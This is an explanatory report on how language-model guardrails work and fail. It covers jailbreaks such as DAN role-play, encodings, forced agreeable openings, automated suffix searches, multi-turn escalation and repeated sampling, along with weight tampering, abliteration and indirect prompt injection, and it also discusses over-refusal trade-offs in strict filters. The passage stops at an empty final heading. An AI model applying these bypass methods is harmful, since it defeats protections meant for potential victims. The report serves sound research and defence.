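# How language model guardrails are defeated, and what changes when capable models run on local hardware

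## What guardrails are and where they run

Guardrails are measures that stop a language model from producing or doing something harmful, such as giving instructions for a weapon, writing working malware or making a payment the user never approved. Developers have built them into chatbots since before ChatGPT's public release in late 2022, and users, criminals and researchers have tried to get around them for about as long. How well a guardrail works depends partly on its design and partly on whose computer it runs on.

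A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates how likely each possible next token is, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation uses numbers called weights, usually billions of them, stored in a large file. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of examples, then turns the model into an assistant. At the common precision of 16 bits per weight, a billion weights take up two gigabytes. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file so that smaller models fit on edge devices, meaning users' own phones, laptops and home computers.

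The model draws its tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. This randomness matters a good deal when measuring whether a guardrail works.

### One request through a hosted service

A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Suppose a user asks for working ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable public model at its release in September 2026, has enough detail to follow the request from start to finish.

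OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, for accounts the company has assessed as higher risk, it switches the model to a stricter setting in which it refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help. The same request can therefore face different limits depending on which account sends it.

The service then puts a system prompt, which the user normally does not write, in front of the user's message. It sets out the assistant's role and rules. A provider can change it quickly, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the previous generation of models, gives this as one reason the system message contains the rules for when an agent must ask for confirmation. A provider can also change the prompt during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can add instructions that steer the reply when automated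 checks indicate that a user may be seeking spam or malware. The weakness is that the model receives the system prompt as text in the same stream as everything the user types, so its rules hold only as well as developers have trained the model to rank the platform's instructions above the user's.

The request also goes through a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Google's developer documentation recommends both input classifiers, which often target attempts to get around the rules, and output classifiers, which catch what safety training has let through. Astra's version has two tiers. A fast classifier decides only whether a message touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. Ransomware falls under cybersecurity, so the conversation goes to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model matches the response to a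 list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

Refusal training is the guardrail layer inside the main model. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with safe replies, and on similar-looking harmless requests paired with helpful replies. OpenAI draws its biology examples from real use, synthetic data and mixtures of the two built around threat scenarios. The harmless examples are meant to limit over-refusal, where the model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Improving safety on harmful requests can increase over-refusal. On OpenAI's biology test, the safety score for the most severe requests rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to 0.998 for Astra, while the score for not refusing benign requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

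The model's training should make it refuse a plainly worded request for ransomware. If the user finds a wording that gets past the training, the model starts to write an answer. In higher-risk areas, OpenAI runs activation classifiers while the model writes. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce each token, and certain patterns in them indicate that harmful content may be coming. When a classifier detects such a pattern, the service pauses the output while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. These classifiers don't carry over from one model to another, so OpenAI trains a new set for each.

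Guard models sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes miss harmful ones, and the developer has to choose which mistake to make more often. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so its classifiers also block many requests that are close to the line but probably benign. The company accepts that this hinders legitimate security work. Even a cautious system misses some harmful requests. The monitors around GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately hard test set.

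The last layer is account monitoring, which works after a conversation or across many of them. It looks for worrying patterns, which can include messages that look harmless on their own, as OpenAI notes in describing its work on community safety. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can expose an influence operation whose separate messages all look ordinary. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then watch the account more closely, restrict what it can do, invite the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, or ban the user. So even if the would-be extortionist gets one answer, they may lose the account before they get many more.

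How much protection the layers provide together depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal training lets through one ransomware request in twenty and the guard models miss one in five. If the failures are independent, one request in a hundred gets past both. If the wording that gets past the main model also gets past the guard models, the figure stays close to one in twenty. This is why OpenAI keeps its safety training for biology separate from the training of its classifiers.

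### Three arrangements

Almost everything in this sequence happens on the provider's servers. Move the model elsewhere and most of the layers stay behind.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It makes little difference to the developer whether the user runs it on a home computer or on rented servers. A company that rents out servers can close a customer's account, but it is not the developer and has no particular reason to read what the customer's model writes. (If some other firm offers an open-weight model as a service, that firm becomes the provider and decides which layers to add.) *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic screens queries to its hosted models and can shut down accounts, whereas a downloaded model has no such filters and nobody can revoke access to it. The downloaded weights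 do include the model's refusal training, but the user can undo it, and according to the same article, retraining a safe open model to comply with harmful requests is surprisingly easy.

A developer can also ship a closed model on a phone or laptop, as part of the operating system or an app. The developer does not publish the weights, but they must be in the device's memory for the model to run, so their secrecy depends on the device's security. The model still runs inside the developer's software, which can include a system prompt and a small guard model. These layers work much as they would on a server unless the owner breaks into that software, which puts the owner in nearly the same position as someone running an open-weight model.

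| Layer | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own or rented hardware | Closed model inside a phone or laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer controls it and can replace the model at any time | Present at download; the holder can remove it | Developer controls it through software updates, unless the owner extracts the weights |
| System prompt | Developer controls it, and can change it mid-conversation | Whoever runs the model writes it | Developer controls it while the device's software is intact |
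| Input and output guard models | Developer controls them | Only if whoever runs the model installs them | Developer can include them if they fit on the device; an owner who breaks in can bypass them |
| Account monitoring | Developer controls it | None | None for conversations that stay on the device |

The table covers only the layers of a guardrail. A developer loses other powers when its model leaves its servers, such as the ability to withdraw the model.

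### Jailbreaks and tampering

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent, without changing its weights. OpenAI defines jailbreaks as prompts that circumvent refusal training, and its jailbreak tests of Astra alone exclude the production classifiers. Anthropic uses the term for prompts that bypass a model's safeguards in general. A guard model may still stop a jailbreak in OpenAI's narrower sense, so the two companies' success rates may not measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also count changes to a model's settings, such as a rewritten system prompt or a different way of sampling tokens. They note that attacks that need access to the weights require separate treatment.

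Those attacks are called tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity so that its safeguards stop working. The attacker may fine-tune the model on a small set of examples or target only its refusals. Targeting only refusals is called refusal removal, and one common form is abliteration. Tamper resistance is how much effort an attacker who has the weights needs to undo a safeguard.

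A jailbreak affects one conversation at a time, and a provider that learns of it can train the model to resist it or train a guard model to recognise it, so attackers have to keep finding new ones. Tampering needs to succeed only once, because the altered model then complies with plainly worded requests, and whoever altered it can give copies to people with no skill. Tampering usually requires having the weights, although a provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model also gives them a limited way to do it.

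### The owner and the outsider

So far the attacker has been the user. When the user also owns the device, they have a reason to remove the guardrails, and nobody else can enforce them. The people the guardrails protect, such as the ransomware victim, do not control the device.

Unlike the owner, an outsider who attacks someone else's assistant has no access to the weights and cannot switch off a guard model. If the assistant reads its owner's email and can act on it, the attacker can send a message containing text that the assistant may mistake for an instruction, such as one to forward private files. OpenAI calls this an indirect prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions placed in third-party content to redirect an agent beyond what its user asked for. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, the owner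 is the victim and wants the guardrails to work. A safeguard on a laptop can therefore be worth having against a stranger's email even if it does almost nothing to stop the laptop's owner.

Hosted services have additional defenses against planted text. OpenAI runs a monitor alongside Astra that checks for signs that the agent is acting outside its user's instructions. The monitor can pause the conversation, though harm may occur first. Astra has also become harder to redirect. The security firm Gray Swan tested it with 1,810 selected attacks in coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

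### Attack success rate

The phrase "within 15 attempts" is essential to that result. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack gets the model to comply, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester sends each of ten harmful requests ten times, and the model complies on five of the 100 attempts, each time on a different request. The attack success rate is 5% per attempt but 50% per request, because half of the requests eventually got an answer.

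If each attempt on a request has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where 90 attempts raise the chance to about 60% without any improvement in the attack. The researchers also measured the effect on Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, using 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. The model complied with none of the requests when each was tried once, but when each was tried 100 times at an ordinary temperature, a fairly strict automated judge counted success on 50% of them. A uniform chance of about 0.7% per attempt would produce that figure. Nguyen and colleagues take the result as a sign that refusal training suppresses harmful answers without reliably excluding them.

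Published comparisons often mix the two kinds of rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a well-known case where one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, while another scored 31% against the same model with only one. In their own experiment, they sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each at a very high temperature and reached 83%, close to the 88% that earlier researchers had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The comparison is rough because the judges were not identical, but it suggests that much of the success of some elaborate jailbreaks comes from repeated attempts.

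The choice of judge can distort an attack's measured success rate as badly as the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases and 2.7% under a stricter one. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses had only translated the request back into English.

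The best measure of an attack's success rate depends on where the model runs. A hosted service records each attempt, and its account monitors are likely to notice someone who asks for ransomware a hundred times in an evening. Nobody monitors attempts on the user's own laptop, so the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is the more realistic measure there, and a single-attempt rate will tend to understate the risk.

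## Prompts that defeat refusal training, 2022 to 2026

### Role-play and the first patches

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users started posting prompts that got it to answer requests it normally refused. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a long set of instructions for playing a character without the assistant's restrictions. People swapped these prompts on social media and on a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could vote for their favourites. By August 2023 researchers were studying the prompts, and *Do Anything Now* (2023) characterised and evaluated the ones in circulation.

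Developers responded by training their models against the attacks they saw. This made sense because they could add any publicly shared prompt to their training data, and the companies were fairly optimistic about the results. Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that he was "encouraged by degree of alignment we've achieved so far", though he added that the work was only beginning. Anthropic announced Claude v1.3 that April as safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks, but neither company promised that patching would end jailbreaks.

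Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested how broadly the patches worked. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own searches for weaknesses, which the models' safety training should therefore have covered, and tried about 30 jailbreak methods on each. The requests almost never worked without a jailbreak. One role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat worked on 75% of them against GPT-4 and on none against Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. As a side effect, Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same framing. Other methods still worked against Claude. The best one succeeded on 84% of the requests, and at least one method succeeded on each of the 32.

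Wei and colleagues labelled the replies by hand, but they counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Their rates show how often refusals failed, which isn't quite the same as how often an attacker got something useful.

### Why safety training fails

The paper's lasting contribution is its two-part explanation. The first part is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. For example, a publisher's chatbot may have learned never to reveal the ending of a novel when a reader asks for a one-sentence summary of every chapter. The chatbot can't follow this ordinary instruction without giving away the ending. What it does depends on how strongly training reinforced each aim. Text prediction favours giving the ending away, because once the chatbot has summarised nineteen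 of twenty chapters, the most likely continuation is a twentieth summary.

Wei and colleagues tested this by changing one part of an attack at a time. One attack steered GPT-4 towards opening its reply in a way that made a refusal unlikely. It worked on 22% of the requests, but on only 6% with a neutral opening. Another attack, which ruled out the usual language of refusal, fell from 25% to zero when they reversed its instructions. The altered prompts were just as odd and just as long, so the attacks seem to succeed because of the conflict itself.

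The second part is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a large and varied body of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so some of its abilities extend to cases its refusals don't cover. Suppose the publisher used only English questions to train the chatbot to keep the ending secret. A reader who asks in Welsh may get the answer, because the model learned Welsh in its general training but not to keep the secret in Welsh.

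More capable models can be more vulnerable to these prompts. When Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into a standard text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them, which kept it safe by accident. GPT-4 could read them and answered 34% of them. The researchers concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem, and that safety measures need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter can't screen a conversation written in an encoding it is unable to read.

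Their strongest attacks combined several simple ones, and the best combination worked on 94% of the requests against GPT-4. This makes it hard to defend a model by patching one prompt at a time, since a few dozen techniques can form a vast number of combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also combined techniques, choosing ones that models resist individually, to test whether safety training generalizes.

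The explanation has held up well, but it is still partly conjecture. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models, and they described their confirmation of it as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for particular failures were not sufficiently understood.

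### Automated search and transfer

Until mid-2023, finding a good jailbreak took human ingenuity. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program adds text to a harmful request and keeps altering that text to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. This exploits competing objectives, because a reply that begins with agreement tends to continue that way. The added text can be meaningless to a human reader. The program needs the model's weights to calculate which alterations are likely to help.

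A search program used 25 harmful requests to develop a single piece of text that also worked on 84% of 100 new requests against a small version of Llama 2. The best earlier automated method worked on 35%. Earlier searches had rarely produced text that worked reliably against a model with refusal training.

More surprisingly, attacks found on open models also worked on closed ones. Zou and colleagues developed several texts on the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco, then added them to 388 harmful requests sent to commercial models whose weights they had never seen. At least one text worked on 86.6% of the requests against GPT-3.5, 66.0% against Google's PaLM 2, 47.9% against the first Claude model they tested and 46.9% against GPT-4. Without the added text, none of these models answered more than 8% of the requests. Repeated attempts raised these figures. The best single text worked on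 47.4% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 34.5% against GPT-4, and for PaLM 2 the researchers also generated eight replies each time.

The attacks did not transfer reliably, and Claude 2 complied with only 2.1% of the requests. The researchers suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output, so an attack tuned to one would suit the other. They also found that running the search for too long could make an attack transfer less well, because it overfitted to the models used to develop it.

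An attacker can make thousands of failed attempts on an open model on their own hardware, where a hosted service's defenders can't see them, and then send the service only the attacks that look promising. If a similar enough open model exists, withholding the hosted model's weights therefore doesn't fully protect it from attacks that need weights to develop.

Manual rewording still helped. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that the automated attack had failed to get past GPT-3.5, and got answers to nearly all of them.

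### Longer conversations

Wei and colleagues had left open how much more an attacker could achieve over several rounds of conversation, but there are good reasons to expect an advantage. A model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so a string of cooperative answers makes another one more likely. An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks much like the examples the model learned to refuse. And if most of those examples were short exchanges, refusals may generalize poorly to long ones. These reasons are inferred from the two failure modes, and the experiment below did not test them.

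In November 2025 the networking company Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a comparison of eight open-weight models by Chang, Conley and colleagues. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single-message attacks covering different threats and techniques. They also had an attacker model hold longer conversations with each one, using five strategies, including gradual escalation and splitting a request into parts. Another language model judged the results.

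| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5 Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS 20B | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |
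| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% | 4.9 |

Attacks on every model succeeded more often in conversations than in single prompts. The success rate was about 1.7 to 8.5 times as high, while Cisco advertises two to ten times. The choice among the five strategies mattered surprisingly little, and a model that resisted one tended to resist the others. Each strategy succeeded between 89% and 95% of the time against Mistral's model, and between 36% and 43% against OpenAI's.

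It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from conversation itself. Chang and colleagues attribute it to the models' inability to maintain their defences over extended dialogue, which nearly restates the result. A longer conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If every request had the same independent 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in about seven attempts would match the multi-turn average. Real attempts aren't that independent, so repetition probably doesn't account for the whole gap, but a fair comparison would have given the single-message attacks the same number of tries.

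Cisco attributes Gemma's small gap to Google's emphasis on safety, but that explanation is uncertain. Gemma 3 1B is by far the smallest model in the group, and it did worse than half of the others on single messages. It may sometimes have failed to follow a complicated attack, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with encoded text. Cisco also sells security products for AI systems, and its failure rates include leaked system prompts as well as harmful answers.

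### Defences that passed fixed tests

As attacks improved, researchers proposed many defences and reported attack success rates close to zero for a good number of them. Most of those rates came from testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. A real attacker who fails will look at what happened and try something else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). In their adaptive attacks, the attacker tries a prompt, sees how well it works, and uses the result to choose the next one. Some versions used the model's weights, some trained another language model to write better attacks, and some kept and varied the most successful prompts. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand in an online contest.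 For most of the 12 defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Most of these defences guard against prompt injection, but two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are aimed mainly at jailbreaks. RPO adds protective text to the model's prompt, optimised against a collection of known attacks. Adaptive attacks got past it on 96% to 98% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. Circuit Breakers trains the model itself against examples of attacks, but adaptive attacks got past it on 100% of the requests. The gap between results on fixed benchmarks and under adaptive attack was clearest among the injection defences, where the attack success rate against one rose from 2% to 96%. Guard models did little better when the attacker could see their verdicts.

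The explanation is again mismatched generalization, this time in the defence. Designers tune a defence on known attacks and test it on similar ones, so a good score is mainly evidence that it works against those, while attackers can use different kinds. Researchers on image recognition had learned this a decade earlier, when simple variations of known attacks defeated one published defence after another. Image models did gain some real resistance from training that kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, but only to the kinds of attack used in training.

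Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, rather than how hard it would be to break. They also tested each defence by itself. A safeguard that fails under those conditions can still stop a casual user, or slow an attack enough for a hosted service to notice it.

The contest is also a reason not to rely too heavily on automated tests. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded every time. A low success rate in an automated test may just mean the automated attacker was weak.

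### Leading models in 2026

Refusal training has improved since 2023. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, compared newer and older models on HarmBench and on a fresh set of requests, to check whether the newer models did better only because they had seen the benchmark in training. Their advantage was 40.2% on HarmBench and 36.0% on the new requests. Training two older models directly on the benchmark made them more resistant, but they did not catch up with the newer ones. The improvement therefore seems to be mostly real.

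Refusal training protects models much better against fixed attacks than adaptive ones. *aiXamine* (2026), a platform for comparing models, includes a test called *Jailbroken*, which disguises 522 harmful questions using techniques from the 2023 paper of the same name. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5 resisted 98.8% of these attacks and Gemini 3 resisted 94.9%. The two models and Claude 4.5 scored about the same on this fixed test, but under PAIR, a 2023 method in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each refusal, GPT-5 dropped to 75% and Gemini 3 to 20%, while Claude 4.5 stayed at 96%.

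The largest of the recent studies, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), tested Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed. The attacks included fixed disguises, a single persuasive rewording, and an adaptive search that tries several lines of attack and develops the most promising. The attacker models were open-weight models with their refusals removed, running on local hardware.

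| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Adaptive search, counting only cases with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

The encodings and disguises that worked on GPT-4 in 2023 have almost stopped working on these models. Franco tried six on each request, and together they succeeded against Opus 4.8 on at most about 1% of requests. Putting a request in a believable setting, which falls under competing objectives, still works. This may be harder to train away. A model can learn to refuse encoded requests with little inconvenience to anyone, but refusing every novelist or fraud investigator would make it much less useful.

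Newer versions were not always more resistant. Persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, although Franco used a newer attacker model in the later round, which may account for some of the difference. Under adaptive search, however, Fable 5.1 complied with child-safety requests less often than Fable 5 did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions. It also describes the model's general safety results as mixed compared with the previous version, and says the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

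Differences between companies can be much larger. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,500 fixed attacks built from 67 mostly public techniques (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of the 500 attacks that experts helped assemble, 385 met that standard against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 met it against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with random combinations of techniques was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models it was more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

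Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, so the clean results for Claude and GPT are compatible with Franco's findings. The report also gives a small example of the effect of patching. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in every other area they found at least as many in the newer model.

None of these figures for closed models measures refusal training alone, because the testers used hosted services that may have had their own filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5's service passes queries on some topics to Opus 4.8, so a test of Fable 5 may be scoring Opus 4.8's answer. Fable 5 also returned nothing to 44% of Franco's persuasion and search attempts. When Franco excluded the attempts without a reply, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under adaptive search almost disappeared.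 On requests about phishing and ransomware, the two attacks together succeeded 26.7% of the time against Opus 4.8 and almost never against either Fable model, a difference that either better refusals or a filter could explain.

Open-weight models give a cleaner view of refusal training because they can run without a provider's filters, but the evidence from them is mixed. In *aiXamine*, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B resisted 99% of PAIR attacks, more than any closed model tested. An earlier, slightly larger Qwen model failed in 86% of Cisco's conversations. The newer model may be that much stronger, but PAIR has been public since 2023, so Alibaba could have trained against it. A high score on one well-known adaptive attack is only modest evidence that a model will resist a new one.

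When a refusal fails, the consequences are also greater than they used to be. Jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse, which gave some protection. At Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss across 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbroken models being less capable.

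Anthropic doesn't rely on refusal training alone for the most dangerous subjects. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes a single model released in two forms. The form open to everybody has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations must apply for the other.

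## Classifiers and account monitoring around hosted models, 2023 to 2026

A guard model only has to classify text, so it avoids the competing objectives that weaken refusal training. Its developer can also retrain it without changing the main model. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, helped establish the approach, and Google, IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba have since published guard models.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how much protection each layer adds. It used a sample of prompts that outside testers had written to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version of the model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This share was low probably because the testers had often reworded a question so heavily that its meaning changed. Refusal training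 reduced the share only to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the input cut it to 2%, and adding a second on the output cut it to 0.5%.

### Setting the threshold

Developers usually build a guard model by fine-tuning an ordinary language model on texts labelled harmful or harmless, so that it can score how likely a new text is to be harmful. The developer then picks a threshold, and the service blocks any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. To reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests, the developer needs a better classifier.

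In early 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured both kinds of error on three commercial cloud platforms. For *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, it set every filter to the strictest level and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 known jailbreaks. The most lenient platform's input filter blocked one harmless prompt and 53% of the jailbreaks. The second platform's blocked six harmless prompts and 91% of the jailbreaks. The strictest platform's blocked 92% of the jailbreaks, two more than the second platform's, and 131 harmless prompts, 95 of which were mathematics questions.

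The results come from three different products, not one classifier at three thresholds, but they show how poor the tradeoff between stopping attacks and allowing harmless requests can become when a filter is strict. All three filters had trouble with code review requests, presumably because harmless code and attack code look alike.

### Tests of published guard models

Guard models, like refusal training, can do well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts, about two thirds of them harmful. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but Young wrote 145 for the study, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research. Young ran each prompt once through each guard model.

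Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. The gap between the two sets was 6.5 percentage points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young suspects that some developers trained their guard models on the public prompts, which would make the usual benchmark scores misleading.

That is plausible, but the comparison is flawed because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, while the public set also contained hundreds of harmless ones. A guard model that lets too much through would therefore score worse on the new set even if it had seen neither. The Llama Guard models, for example, correctly allowed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. The new set is also small, but its margin of error of about eight points is far too little to explain a 57-point drop.

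Young also found that two of the guard models, one from Nvidia and one from IBM, sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it, which they can do because they are built from language models.

In 2026, Cisco tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that classifies content according to a written policy. Cisco ran it as a chatbot alongside the ordinary gpt-oss models and recorded how often attacks succeeded.

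| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

At both sizes, the safeguard version was easier to attack. Cisco tested it as a chatbot, which OpenAI doesn't intend it to be, so the results don't measure how well it screens another model's traffic. Cisco points out that anyone can download the weights and use them as a chatbot anyway, although someone looking for a compliant chatbot has easier options. The figures also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. In Cisco's November 2025 comparison, the ordinary 20b model failed in 39.66% of conversations, half its rate in this test.

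### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in January 2025, are the most thoroughly documented guard models around a hosted service. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. The reasoning is that a novice trying to build a weapon needs correct answers to many questions and can't tell when one is wrong, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful.

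Training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, it lists acquiring restricted chemicals as blocked and high-school chemistry as allowed. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers for every category, and another model filters out any refusals. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles. They also use a model to invent new attacks, and they add a large pool of harmless text. If a new danger emerges, they can edit the list and generate new training data.

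The input classifier checks the user's prompt, and the output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. After T′ tokens, the output classifier estimates p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_T′), the probability that the full reply will be harmful given the tokens so far. Its training penalises wrong estimates at every position, so it learns to detect harmful replies before they are complete. The service cuts the reply off when the estimate passes a threshold.

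Anthropic invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne to test a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic told them how the system worked, gave them ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail of an answer from an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

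None of the 113 reports that testers submitted succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best tester succeeded on six questions across all their reports. One report of an apparent universal jailbreak succeeded because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier was triggered.

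Sharma and colleagues use the best tester's record to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a project with many steps. Suppose that each step requires a detailed answer and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting it. The chance of getting all the answers for ten independent steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard to ask about. Testers got past the classifiers on the easiest of the ten questions in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in four, so an attacker's chances depend considerably on which information they lack.

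The bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial service. Anthropic therefore built a more usable version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. The researchers chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. For example, the false alarm rate could rise by no more than half a percentage point on sets of everyday multi-turn conversations.

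They tested this version with automated attacks on chemical-weapons questions, including 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The computing power needed to run the service rose by 23.7%. With a broader list that also covered the other weapon types, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

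People spent thousands of hours attacking a system that was too strict to use, and the usable one faced mostly automated attacks. The January 2025 results made classifiers look promising, but they didn't show whether one system could be both hard to break and practical to use.

### The 2026 version

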